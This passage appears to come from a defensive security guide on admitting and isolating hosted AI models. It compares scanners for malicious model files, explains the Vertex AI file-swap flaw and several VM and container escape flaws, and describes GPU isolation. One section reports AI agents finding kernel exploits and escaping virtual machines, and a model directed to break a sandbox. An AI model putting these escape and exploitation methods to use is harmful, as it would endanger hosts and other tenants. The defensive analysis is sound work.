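Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners on Hugging Face with their own exploits, several weeks after the vulnerabilities became public and with the site's permission. The site gave two of the three Skops exploits the overall label "Safe". None of its scanners supported the Skops format, but one reported "No issue" and another "not a model". PickleScan missed a malicious pickle because its file name ended in `.skops`, but detected the same file under a usual pickle name. The site also labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" when they contained a Lambda layer, a feature for including custom Python code.

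Two 2026 papers propose runtime analysis, with different rules for deciding what is suspicious. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, which looks for known harmful behaviour. It links each system call to the loading or inference step that caused it, then compares the sequence with 195 patterns. One pattern is reading a credential file, connecting to an outside address and sending data there.

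*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes RE-MOAT, a tool that instead checks a model's behaviour against a list of permitted actions. Because models loaded by the same framework make similar requests to the operating system, the researchers ran about 1,600 models to learn what is normal for each framework during loading and inference. They checked every new kind of action by hand. The resulting lists have only 27 distinct entries in total. RE-MOAT flags anything else, such as a network connection while a model loads from a local file.

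Both papers used a public test set of pickle-based models from an earlier project, PickleBall. PickleBall is a defence that works out from a library's source code which functions a model needs and blocks the rest during loading. The table gives Ali and Case's results for every tool except RE-MOAT, whose developers tested it on a slightly adjusted version of the set.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught | False alarms on benign files | What it misses |
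|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Static; list of dangerous functions | 79 of 84 (94%) | 16 of 252 (6%) | Functions not on the list; pickles nested inside others |
| ModelScan | Static; list of dangerous functions | 75 of 84 (89%) | 16 of 252 (6%) | Functions not on the list; files built to stop its parser early |
| ModelAudit | Static; broader rules | 82 of 84 (98%) | 91 of 252 (36%) | Compressed joblib files; it also hangs on some models |
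| PickleBall | Blocks unexpected functions during loading | 84 of 84 (100%) | 51 of 252 (20%) | Attacks outside pickle, or after loading |
| ModelShield | Runtime; patterns of harmful behaviour | 47 of 84 (56%) | 0 of 252 | Payloads that fail, wait or do nothing harmful in the test |
| RE-MOAT | Runtime; list of permitted behaviour | 59 of 80 (74%) | 0 of 254 | Payloads that stay within permitted behaviour or fail to run |

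The runtime tools look weak at catching malicious files, partly because many files in the set are demonstrations that only print a message. Of the 37 files ModelShield missed, 23 ran but did nothing harmful. Another five needed software that the test machine lacked, and ModelShield caught all five once Ali and Case had installed it. All 21 files that RE-MOAT missed printed text, failed to run or never executed their payload. Digregorio and colleagues relabelled these as benign and then reported no false positives or false negatives. Relabelling them is reasonable for measuring attacks on a host but too lenient for admission, since a weights file that prints a message has already run code it should not contain.

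False-alarm rates matter more than they seem to because malicious models are rare. Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 models. Together the scanners flagged 565, of which only eight were malicious. A team reviewing about 70 alarms for each real attack will probably start ignoring them. ModelShield caught five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before their payloads ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further, so it matched no pattern. An admission check should reject any model that reads such a file, even if it does nothing else.

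Runtime analysis did best against disguised attacks. Ali and Case tried 29 published ways of evading scanners. ModelShield, which uses runtime analysis, detected all 29, while the best static scanner, ModelAudit, detected 19. In a wider search of 145,000 models, they found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. The static scanners caught between 29% and 93% of these, but that comparison favours ModelShield because ModelShield had found all 41.

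In a survey of Hugging Face, RE-MOAT flagged 23 of 77,974 model files, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. But they had excluded another 10,815 files that needed extra software, and they didn't measure how many malicious files RE-MOAT had missed.

Published detection and false-alarm rates also depend on how researchers run a tool. Ali and Case report that Fickling, a pickle analyser from Trail of Bits, caught only two of the 84 malicious files and flagged every benign one, because it could not parse PyTorch's archives. In the 2026 comparison by Digregorio and colleagues, Fickling caught every malicious file and flagged 38% of benign ones. They describe a mode in which Fickling checks pickles during loading, which probably explains the difference. A team should test its scanner in the mode it will use, on files like those it expects to admit.

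Speed is not much of an obstacle to runtime analysis. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with about two seconds for ModelScan. File size could be a bigger obstacle. Ali and Case limited each file to 5 gigabytes and used machines with 16 gigabytes of memory, whereas a trial load of the largest language models would need a machine similar to the production one.

### Microsoft's four checks before release

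Before Microsoft releases one of its "highest-visibility models" on Foundry, it checks the model for malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors and tampering. The backdoor check looks for signs of a supply-chain attack, such as code execution and network calls. A model whose weights contain a hidden trigger for bad answers could pass this check, because it makes no unusual network calls. The tampering check examines the model's layers, components and tensors. It might detect altered weights, but Microsoft doesn't say what it compares them with.

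Microsoft makes no such promise for other models in the catalogue, but a model's catalogue page, or model card, shows whether Microsoft has scanned it. Obscure models are the most likely to miss these checks, and they also get less attention from outside researchers. Microsoft publishes no detection or false-alarm rates, so customers can't compare its scans with the tools above. Customers should do their own checks on any model that isn't marked as scanned or that will read sensitive data.

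### The Vertex AI upload flaw

A scan applies only to the file the scanner read. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in Google's Vertex AI that let an attacker replace a model after the customer uploaded it and before Google loaded it. The customer could have scanned the original thoroughly and still deployed hostile code.

The fault was in the Python software that customers install to use Vertex AI. When a customer uploaded a model, this software placed the files in a storage bucket, a named container for files in Google's cloud. If the customer hadn't chosen a bucket, the software built a name from the customer's project identifier and region, so an outsider who knew the identifier could predict it. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud. The software checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it.

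An attacker could therefore create the bucket first, in their own project, and wait for the customer's software to upload the model to it. The attack required no access to the customer's project, but it worked only if the customer had no default bucket in that region yet and hadn't specified another.

Google then collected the files through a service agent, an identity that the cloud provider owns and a managed service uses to act for a customer. In Unit 42's test, the service agent read the model about 2.5 seconds after the upload, but an automated program had already replaced it at 1.4 seconds. The model was a joblib file, so the attacker's code ran as soon as the customer deployed the model and the serving container loaded it.

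That code asked the metadata service, an internal cloud address from which a workload can obtain its own credentials, for an access token. The token belonged to an account in the tenant project that Google runs for the customer, and it carried the broadest scope that Google Cloud offers. Unit 42 used it to reach three kinds of information:

- model files from other deployments in the same tenant project, including one complete model with its weights
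- the names of datasets and tables in the customer's BigQuery data warehouse, along with lists of who could access the datasets
- logs from the tenant project, which revealed the names of clusters, other active deployments and the addresses of Google's internal software images

The other deployments were in Unit 42's own test environment, so the test didn't show that one customer could steal another's models with this token. Unit 42 also doesn't report reading the contents of the BigQuery tables. But the token gave an intruder far more access than a model needs to answer questions, and revealed information useful for lateral movement.

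Unit 42 found the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the software and reported it on 5 March 2026. Google released the first fix on 31 March in version 1.144.0, which adds a random value to the bucket name so that an attacker can't predict it. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, also checks that the bucket belongs to the customer's project. Customers have to upgrade to get both fixes, and Unit 42 also advises them to name their own staging bucket.

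The fixes keep the upload out of a stranger's bucket, but neither checks that the file Google loads is the one the customer uploaded. Someone who gained write access to the customer's own bucket could still swap the file. Comparing the files' hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from their contents, would reveal the swap because any change to a file alters its hash. This would have exposed the swap in Unit 42's test, where the file grew from 601 bytes to 2,945. If the engine had accepted only safetensors, a swapped file could have changed the model's answers but could not have carried a pickle program.

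### An admission procedure

The six steps below are for a team that loads models on its own machines. On a managed service, the provider does most of this work, and a customer can use the steps as questions to ask the provider.

1. Choose the source and record it. The team should take the model from the maker's own repository, and not from a copy that someone else has modified or compressed. It should note the exact revision, since the files behind a name such as "latest" can change. A verified badge on Hugging Face confirms an organisation's identity and doesn't mean that anyone has audited its files.

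2. Restrict the format. The team should accept weights in safetensors and list every other file in the artifact. Someone who can read Python should review any loading code, along with any setting that names a function or class. If nobody can do the review, the team should choose another model. File sizes are worth a look as well: Ali and Case found a malicious model that claimed to need about 300 megabytes of weights but had a file of only 10 kilobytes.

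3. Verify a hash or signature. The team should hash every file, including code and configuration, and compare the results with values from the model maker if it publishes them. A digital signature is better, because it also shows who approved the files. Neither proves that they are harmless, since an attacker who has taken over the maker's account may be able to publish matching hashes. If only a pickle is available, the team should verify the original, convert it on a disposable machine and hash the result.

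4. Scan the files. A model scanner should check the saved model and a code-analysis tool the Python files. If a scanner doesn't support a format, the team should record the file as unscanned, whatever the label says. A person should look into each alarm before the model goes further.

5. Load the model on trial, without network access. The trial machine should be a disposable virtual machine with the same engine version and settings as production, but with no credentials or real data. The team should also send the model some sample prompts, because 19 of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found acted when someone used them, not when they loaded. The team should reject a model that tries to open a connection, start a shell or read files that it doesn't need. A list of permitted behaviour suits this step better than patterns of theft, which may never complete on a machine that can't send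 data out. Some payloads wait for a date or a particular input, so a quiet trial lowers the risk without removing it.

6. Promote the exact files that passed. The team should copy them to a storage bucket that it has named itself, where only the release process can write and production can only read. Before each load, the production machine should download the files, hash its local copy and open that same copy. If it checked the files in the bucket and then downloaded them again, it would create another window for a swap. A new revision of the model has to go through all six steps. After an engine upgrade, the team should repeat the trial load, because a new version may handle the same files differently.

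## Choosing the compute boundary: container, microVM or virtual machine

A malicious model can behave normally during a trial load and act only in production, so it needs to run inside a boundary that can contain hostile code. The options are a container, a container with an extra layer such as gVisor, a microVM, a full virtual machine and a dedicated host. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few virtual devices, so it starts quickly and exposes little to attack. A dedicated host is a physical machine the provider reserves for one tenant.

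### What an attacker has to break

An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so to break out, an attacker needs only one serious flaw in a part of that kernel that the container can reach.

Such flaws are common. In spring 2026, a Linux flaw called Copy Fail let an ordinary process alter the kernel's in-memory copies of files. E2B explains that containers on a host share those copies, so a change made from one container reaches every tenant on the machine. E2B sells microVM sandboxes and has an interest in the comparison, but its reasoning is sound. The security company CrowdStrike confirmed on 4 May that attackers were using the flaw (quoted in cloudmagazin, 2026). In a bulletin dated 13 May, AWS (2026) treated Copy Fail as one of a class of related kernel flaws and was still updating its patch dates.

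OpenAI's research suggests that the Linux kernel still has many exploitable flaws. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's agents found and exploited 948 flaws that give an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine, at about $1,280 each. Code in a container probably can't reach all of them, but at that price a shared kernel is a poor boundary between tenants who might attack each other.

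Google's gVisor puts a program called the Sentry, which imitates a Linux kernel, between the container and the host's kernel. The Sentry handles the container's system calls itself and makes a narrower set of its own calls to the host. To break out of the container, an attacker has to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that those calls can reach.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) measured how much of the host's kernel these designs use. The researchers ran the same small workloads in five sandbox products on one Linux server, with default settings. The ordinary container made 57 to 62 different kinds of system call to the host, gVisor made 33 to 41, and Firecracker, a microVM engine, made 13. Filters on the host would have allowed up to 84 kinds from gVisor and 55 from Firecracker, but the researchers found no such filter on the container's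 main process. These counts indicate how much code an attacker could try to exploit, but they don't measure how hard each design is to break. The study did not cover attacks by one tenant on another.

Firecracker, which AWS developed and open-sourced, gives each microVM its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel is still inside the guest and needs a flaw in Firecracker, in KVM (the part of the Linux kernel that acts as a hypervisor), or elsewhere in the host's kernel to get out. Firecracker also comes with a "jailer", a program that restricts the Firecracker process in case someone breaks out of the microVM.

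The jailer can also have flaws. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes one that could let a user overwrite files on the host under certain conditions. The flaw did not affect AWS's services, because AWS restricts access to the host and to the jailer's folder. A company that ran the same software without those restrictions may have been exposed until it upgraded to version 1.13.2 or 1.14.1.

An operator's update speed can matter more than its choice of engine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that engine developers typically had a fix ready on the day of a coordinated disclosure, but some products took far longer to adopt new versions. Arrakis, a sandbox product built on the Cloud Hypervisor microVM engine, had last updated that engine in February 2025, more than fifteen months before the study.

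A full virtual machine uses the same processor features as a microVM. The hypervisor keeps a table that maps each guest's memory addresses to the host's real ones, and the processor blocks any access outside that table. The main difference is that a full virtual machine usually has more virtual devices. On KVM, QEMU often provides the disks, screen and network card, and it is a large program with many features that an attacker can probe. AWS's Nitro System, the basis of its EC2 virtual machines, leaves less software on the host. AWS says that Nitro handles input and output on separate hardware cards and uses a deliberately minimised hypervisor. A buyer therefore can't judge the strength of the boundary well without knowing how the virtual machine is implemented.

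A virtual machine's isolation also depends on how the host is configured. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) describes how researchers read about 127 gigabytes of a DigitalOcean server's memory from inside their own virtual machine. The flaw affected only AMD hosts with nested virtualisation enabled, a feature that lets a guest run virtual machines of its own. When an inner machine reset, KVM could leave the processor using a translation table in memory that the kernel had already freed. A guest that gained control of that memory could reach any part of the host's memory. Many providers were unaffected because they had not enabled nested virtualisation on AMD hosts. An inference engine doesn't need the feature, so the operator should leave it off.

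With a dedicated host, the provider's control plane enforces the separation by placing no other tenant on the machine, so an attacker who escapes has no other tenants to attack there. The attacker could still use the host's credentials or network connections to reach other systems. A dedicated host therefore limits the damage from an escape but doesn't make escaping harder.

### What each boundary costs

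The figures for start time and memory below are rough, and they exclude the time and memory that the model itself needs.

| Boundary | What enforces the separation | What an attacker must break | Start time and extra memory | GPU support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel | Under a second; almost no extra memory | Easy, through the host's GPU driver |
| gVisor | The Sentry, then the host's kernel | The Sentry and the host's kernel | About a second; some memory for the Sentry | Partial; the Sentry passes selected calls to the host's NVIDIA driver |
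| MicroVM | The processor, the hypervisor and a small device program | The device program, the hypervisor or the host's kernel | A fraction of a second; a few megabytes plus a guest kernel | Depends on the engine |
| Full virtual machine | The processor, the hypervisor and its device software | The device software, the hypervisor or the host's kernel | Seconds to minutes; a complete guest operating system | Good; the host can assign a whole GPU to the guest |
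| Dedicated host | The provider's placement of tenants, plus any boundary above | The same boundary, then the provider's network controls to reach other tenants | Minutes or longer; the tenant pays for the whole machine | Good |

Firecracker's developers advertise a start time of about 125 milliseconds and less than 5 megabytes of extra memory per microVM. Those savings matter to a service that runs thousands of short jobs but make little difference to a large model. Loading 50 gigabytes of weights onto a GPU at an assumed 5 gigabytes per second takes ten seconds, so starting the virtual machine even several seconds faster gains little.

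GPU support is a better reason to prefer one boundary over another. A container uses the GPU driver in the host's kernel, which exposes a large, complicated piece of software to attackers, and the tools that connect containers to GPUs have also had serious flaws. gVisor limits a container's access to the host's driver but still relies on it. If the host assigns a GPU directly to a virtual machine, the driver runs in the guest's kernel, so a flaw in the driver doesn't immediately give an attacker control of the host.

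Firecracker's original design had no way to attach a GPU, whereas Cloud Hypervisor can assign a physical device to a guest. If a provider says it runs GPU models in microVMs, a buyer should therefore ask which engine it uses and how the guest accesses the GPU.

For most hosted models, the sensible default is a full virtual machine for each tenant, with the GPU assigned to it. The engine can still run in a container inside the virtual machine, which makes it easier to package and update. Vercel (2026), a cloud company that runs code for its customers' AI agents, also runs containers inside microVMs and treats only the microVM as the security boundary.

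### The AWS Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has tried to rule out some hypervisor flaws by mathematical proof. Its Nitro Isolation Engine is a small component, written in Rust, that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices. Mulligan (2025) explains in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that it sits beneath the rest of the Nitro hypervisor and controls the tables that translate guests' memory addresses. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through it and cannot read customers' data directly, so a mistake there should do less harm than the same mistake in KVM, which runs inside the host's kernel.

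Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists four properties that AWS has proved:

- *Confidentiality and integrity.* No unauthorised party can read or change a guest's private data.
- *Functional correctness.* Each verified hypercall, a request that other software makes to the engine, does what its written specification requires.
- *Absence of runtime errors.* The code never fails with an error while running.
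- *Memory safety.* The code never reads or writes outside the memory it should use.

The confidentiality proof shows that someone observing the system's actions cannot distinguish between situations that differ only in a guest's private data, except through information the rules allow the guest to release. For integrity, AWS proved that an operation on one virtual machine leaves another's private state unchanged. This addresses what matters most to tenants, since a hypervisor with well-written code could still map one customer's memory into another's machine.

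AWS wrote the proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each logical step. Mulligan reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in December 2025, and Chong, Dockins and colleagues reported about 330,000 in a later conference talk.

The proofs assume, among other things, that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. Correct hypervisor code cannot by itself stop a flawed processor from leaking data. At a hacker conference in 2025, researchers showed that a seven-year-old type of processor flaw could leak data from AWS and Google clouds, according to SC Media. They obtained only non-sensitive host data from AWS, which said that no guest data on Nitro was affected. Google said it had applied new fixes.

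The proofs also cover less than AWS's phrase "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor" suggests. They concern one component of the hypervisor, and Saidi says they currently cover the calls for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. Chong and colleagues list only the core management calls, guest power management, various utility calls and part of the code that handles memory faults, whereas Mulligan's announcement had described functional correctness "for all operations". Chong and colleagues say that AWS still has to verify the management of PCI devices, the category of hardware that includes most GPUs.

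AWS has released the engine on all instances with its Graviton5 processor, but hasn't announced it for instances with GPUs or Trainium, its own AI chip. AWSInsider (2024) listed AWS's GPU instances as P4, P5, G5 and G6, which all predate Graviton5, so the release doesn't cover them. A newer accelerator instance would qualify only if its main processor were a Graviton5, and the gap in PCI verification would still matter. Nitro's older protections against access by AWS staff apply to GPU, Trainium and Inferentia instances, but they don't come with these proofs.

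A customer whose small model runs on a CPU could choose a Graviton5 instance and benefit from the proofs now. A customer that needs a GPU should judge its machine on AWS's conventional testing and design, and treat the proofs as promising. AWS says it plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Until third parties have done so, customers depend on AWS's account of what the proofs cover.

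### PwnEscape and the Vercel bounty

The Linux flaw PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) showed the weakness of a boundary that depends on a large host kernel. Paulos Yibelo, of the security company pwn.ai, found the flaw after Vercel offered rewards for breaking out of Vercel Sandbox.

Vercel runs each sandbox in its own Firecracker microVM on a bare-metal EC2 machine, a physical server it rents from AWS. Vercel assumes that an attacker already controls everything inside the microVM. A firewall on the host, outside the attacker's reach, limits where the sandbox can connect.

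Vercel's bounty programme ran from 18 August to 1 September 2026 and offered up to $1 million in total. Participants could attack the microVM or the firewall. Vercel required a live demonstration and excluded escapes that only got from the inner container into the microVM. A report could earn between $1,000 and $50,000 depending on severity, with the maximum reserved for a flaw that let an attacker read or change another tenant's data.

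*PwnEscape vulnerability lets you escape KVM* (Cimpanu, 2026) says that PwnEscape earned the maximum payment of $50,000 and was the only report Vercel rated "Critical". Vercel also said that none of the participants had demonstrated access to customers' files, secrets or application data. The full payment still made sense, because another tenant's data would be in the host's memory.

The flaw was in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel. A guest could change a network packet after the host had checked it, which made the host handle the packet incorrectly. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) separates what Yibelo did on Vercel's live service from what he did in his own laboratory:

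- On Vercel's production sandboxes, a guest could read about 32 bytes of host memory with each packet it sent, and could keep sending packets.
- On his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's, Yibelo also crashed the host and ran code on it with full administrator rights.

The leak was a serious threat even without code execution. At an assumed 100,000 packets a second, a guest would collect about 3.2 megabytes of memory each second. Copying 50 gigabytes of weights at that rate would take more than four hours, even if the guest could choose which memory it read. But an access key is only a few dozen bytes long, so a leak lasting seconds or minutes could expose one.

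pwn.ai said that Vercel's sandbox was already hardened beyond normal industry standards and that it had found no misconfiguration. Firecracker keeps the device software small, but guests' packets still reach the network through the host's kernel. In November, pwn.ai used the same flaw to demonstrate a full Firecracker escape, which OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) describes as giving administrator-level code execution on the host. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* concluded that the flaw undercuts "defence-in-depth sandboxing". The jailer is of limited help against such a flaw because it relies on the host's kernel to enforce its restrictions.

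An attacker has to run code inside a guest to use PwnEscape, so a customer who only sends prompts to a model cannot trigger it directly. Malicious model-loading code could trigger it, as could someone who had taken over the inference engine. The Hacker News had found no reports of real attacks by mid-October.

#### The patches

Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reported that Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, confirmed the flaw on 3 October. The technical details were public by 15 October. Michael Tsirkin, a developer at Red Hat, wrote the kernel fix, which checks certain packet data at five places before the kernel uses it. In a message quoted in Wallen's *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability*, Tsirkin wrote that without such a check, a bad packet can "cause a bunch of mischief". He called the change a defence-in-depth measure and distinguished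 it from a fuller check on packets as they enter the kernel. Operators should therefore expect further updates to this code.

*Alerte maximale dans le cloud* (Guyot, 2026) reports that by 19 October hosting companies had begun restarting servers and Debian, a widely used version of Linux, was issuing fixes. Restarts are a particular problem for hosted models because providers often can't move a virtual machine with an attached GPU to another host while it runs. Patching the host may therefore mean stopping the model and reloading its weights. A provider that keeps spare copies of the model on other hosts can patch without taking the service down.

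#### Exposure at AWS, Microsoft and Google

Neither Cimpanu nor Wallen reports a statement from AWS, Microsoft or Google on whether PwnEscape affected their services. Vercel's use of EC2 doesn't show whether AWS was affected, because a customer that rents a bare-metal EC2 server runs its own host kernel. On ordinary EC2 virtual machines, Nitro's separate cards handle networking, so guests' packets may never reach the vulnerable code. AWS services that use Firecracker are closer to Vercel's design, so customers have more reason to ask about them.

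Azure's virtual machines run on Microsoft's own hypervisor rather than KVM, so the same attack is unlikely there. Google uses KVM, but whether its guests could trigger the flaw depends on how its virtual network handles their packets. These are inferences from the providers' designs, so a customer with sensitive data should ask its provider whether guests' packets passed through the affected code and, if so, when it patched the last host.

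### How far the "no magic powers" argument holds

Microsoft's argument that a model is just software, with no "magic powers" to break out of its virtual machine, still holds for inert weights. Even if a model is highly skilled at hacking, the text it produces does nothing to the host until a program acts on it. If a bank uses such a model only to summarise documents, the compute boundary has to contain the same threats as with any other model, namely malicious code in the artifact and attacks on the engine.

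The argument is weaker when a program in the guest runs what the model writes. Like a patient human attacker, an AI agent with a command line can look for a flaw, write code to exploit it, see why the attempt failed and try again. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that an AI agent escaped an ordinary QEMU/KVM virtual machine three times.

Before the bounty, Vercel's chief technology officer directed an open-weight model without safeguards to attack Vercel Sandbox. The model studied the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas and wrote a tool to search for flaws, but it didn't escape. Yibelo's team later succeeded using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning model, but people directed the work and checked the results. None of these cases shows that an agent could escape from Azure.

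Azure's hypervisor has had to withstand skilled attackers for years, but such people are few and expensive. OpenAI's cost of about $1,280 per kernel flaw suggests that their scarcity and expense are ceasing to be much of a limit on attacks. A provider can no longer assume that only a rare attacker will have a new hypervisor flaw.

A capable model could also help malicious code that arrived some other way. Code that runs while the artifact loads could query the model beside it, even on a machine with no internet access, and use the answers to look for a way to escape. This risk is speculative, but guarding against it takes little effort. The operator should put any tools for running model-written code in a separate virtual machine from the engine, and remove virtual devices that the engine doesn't need, because each one exposes more host software to attack.

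### How many tenants one escape exposes

Suppose a server has eight GPUs and eight tenants, with one GPU each, and an attacker controls one tenant's workload. The following assumptions make it possible to compare the boundaries:

- Twelve newly disclosed flaws a year allow an escape from a container, and four allow an escape from a virtual machine.
- An attacker can use each flaw from the day its fix becomes public until the provider patches the host.
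- The provider patches after 14 days, and the periods of exposure don't overlap.

Four is plausible for virtual machines. Researchers disclosed at least five KVM escapes in 2026 (ITscape, Januscape, Zapscape, PwnEscape and the AMD flaw), though some affect only particular configurations. Twelve is a guess for containers, and OpenAI's findings suggest it may be too low.

In the table, a tenant-day means one neighbouring tenant exposed for one day.

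| Arrangement | Neighbours exposed by a flaw like Copy Fail | Neighbours exposed by a flaw like PwnEscape | Days of exposure a year | Tenant-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared container host | 7 | 7 | 12 × 14 = 168 | 7 × 168 = 1,176 |
| Shared host, one virtual machine per tenant | 0 | 7 | 4 × 14 = 56 | 7 × 56 = 392 |
| Dedicated host | 0 | 0 | 56, with no neighbours | 0 |

Fewer flaws let an attacker take control of the host from a virtual machine than from a container. Copy Fail, for example, would give an attacker control of the kernel in one tenant's virtual machine but not of the host. Once an attacker controls the host, however, virtual machines leave as many neighbouring tenants exposed as containers do.

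Patch speed has a large effect on exposure. If the provider patched within one day, the container host would have 84 tenant-days of exposure a year and the virtual machines would have 28. A container host patched in one day would have fewer tenant-days of exposure than virtual machines patched in fourteen. If the provider took 31 days, the container host would be exposed all year, because a new flaw would appear before the provider had fixed the last one.

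Fourteen days is a realistic delay. KVM's maintainers learned of the AMD flaw on 21 October 2026 and merged a fix on 2 November. Anyone could study the fix from then on, but the kernel developers didn't release fixed versions until 17 November. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* reported that Debian's stable releases still lacked the fix on 21 November, nineteen days after the merge. DigitalOcean avoided the wait by applying a live patch, which changes a running kernel without a restart.

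The calculation leaves out flaws that attackers find before anyone else. The AMD flaw had been in the kernel for almost four years, and fast patching would not have protected a tenant whose neighbour already knew about it. The number of tenants affected could also be much higher. If one of the eight workloads is a shared pay-per-token engine, an escape could expose the prompts of every customer whose requests the engine is handling.

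The firm with the complaint records needs one GPU, but a dedicated host would require it to rent all eight. At $7.91 per GPU per hour, the other seven would add about $55 an hour, or roughly $40,000 a month. Few firms would pay this much to protect complaint summaries, and asking the provider for a binding limit on host patching time would be a better first step. If a model needs all eight GPUs, its virtual machine probably fills the server already, so its owner may be able to get a written promise of a dedicated host at little or no extra cost.

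## Isolating the GPU and the memory that requests share

A virtual machine keeps tenants' processors and main memory separate, but a hosted model's weights and prompts are in the GPU's own memory most of the time. Tenants who share a GPU therefore also depend on the GPU and its driver to keep their data apart. If they share an inference engine, they depend on it too.

### Why GPUs are harder to isolate

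Containers on the same host share its large GPU driver as well as its kernel. Lin, Yan and colleagues explain in *GPUBreach* (2026) that NVIDIA's driver allocates GPU memory, switches between programs and sets up page tables, which map each program's memory addresses to physical locations on the card. Anyone who controls the driver can read everything on the GPU and usually controls the machine too.

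A GPU can also read and write the computer's main memory without the processor handling each transfer. A hardware unit called the IOMMU limits which parts of memory a device can reach. If the IOMMU is off, a program that has taken over the GPU may be able to reach any memory on the host.

The third difficulty is that programs on a GPU share caches, memory channels and address-translation hardware. Designers build GPUs this way for throughput, so that little of the chip stands idle. This sharing lets one program's activity slow another's, and whoever runs the second program can learn something about the first by measuring the delay.

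### Passthrough, partitioning and time-sharing

With *passthrough*, the host assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, and the driver runs in that guest.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides some data-centre GPUs into up to seven partitions that run at the same time. According to *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026), each partition has its own compute units, memory controllers, memory and portion of the L2 cache, the large cache that the whole chip otherwise shares.

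Without such partitions, programs on an NVIDIA GPU take turns by default. NVIDIA's vGPU software extends this time-sharing to virtual machines. It gives each virtual machine a fixed part of the GPU's memory and lets each use the compute units for a few milliseconds at a time (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026, *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*).

| Arrangement | What each tenant has to itself | What tenants still share | Suitable use |
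|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-GPU passthrough | The GPU, its memory and the driver | The host's memory system and any links between GPUs | Sensitive data, or a model that fills the GPU |
| MIG | Compute units, L2 cache portions and GPU memory | The connection to the host, some memory-management hardware and, between containers, the driver | Small models whose owners can accept some leakage about their activity |
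| vGPU time-sharing | A fixed part of GPU memory and a driver in its own guest | Compute units and caches, in turns | Light workloads from tenants with little to hide from each other |
| Time-sharing between containers | A separate set of GPU memory addresses | The driver, compute units, caches and physical memory | Several programs that belong to one tenant |

A model that needs one or more complete GPUs gains nothing from partitioning, but a small model that needs 10 gigabytes on an 80-gigabyte card leaves most of an expensive chip unused. MIG is the better way to use that spare capacity, though its partitions are not equivalent to separate GPUs. A provider that advertises "GPU isolation" should say which arrangement it uses and whether each tenant also has its own virtual machine.

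### NVIDIAScape and later toolkit flaws

Operators usually connect containers to GPUs with the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs a helper process with full administrator rights on the host whenever a GPU container starts. In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in this process, CVE-2025-23266. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the helper inherited environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) from the container's image. A malicious image could use one to make the helper load the attacker's code, giving the attacker control of the host.

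The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. It affects toolkit versions through 1.17.7, though versions before 1.17.5 are vulnerable only in one mode. NVIDIA fixed it in 1.17.8. Sources disagree about the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 as affected, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) lists it as fixed, so an administrator should check which toolkit version is running.

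Wiz estimated that the flaw affected thousands of organisations. It considered the flaw most dangerous for services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines, where one customer could have taken the data and models of every other customer on the same hardware. A malicious weights file is less of a concern, because an engine loads it after the helper has finished. But if a model maker delivers its model as a complete container image, the image could carry the attack.

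When each tenant's containers run inside a separate virtual machine, the toolkit and driver run in the guest, so an attacker gains control of that tenant's guest but not of the physical host. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, and advises against relying on containers alone.

The toolkit had another serious flaw in 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's entry for it, published on 1 July with a severity score of 8.5. In versions up to 1.19.0, an attacker could change something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. NVIDIA lists code execution, higher privileges and data tampering as possible results. Its severity rating indicates that the damage can extend beyond the toolkit, though NVIDIA does not call the flaw a container escape. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed version and offers no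 workaround, so operators have to update.

AWS released its Amazon Linux advisory, *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297* (2026), on 20 July, nineteen days after NVIDIA published the flaw. More fixes may follow. The bug-bounty site huntr lists several reports of container escapes through the toolkit from March to May 2026 (huntr's *nvidia / nvidia-container-toolkit*). It marks some as duplicates and others as pending, so the number of separate flaws is unclear.

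### Leftover data in GPU memory

Data can remain in GPU memory after the program that used it has finished. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which such remnants exposed rendered images and the outputs of machine-learning models. For a hosted model, the remnants could include prompts, answers and parts of the weights.

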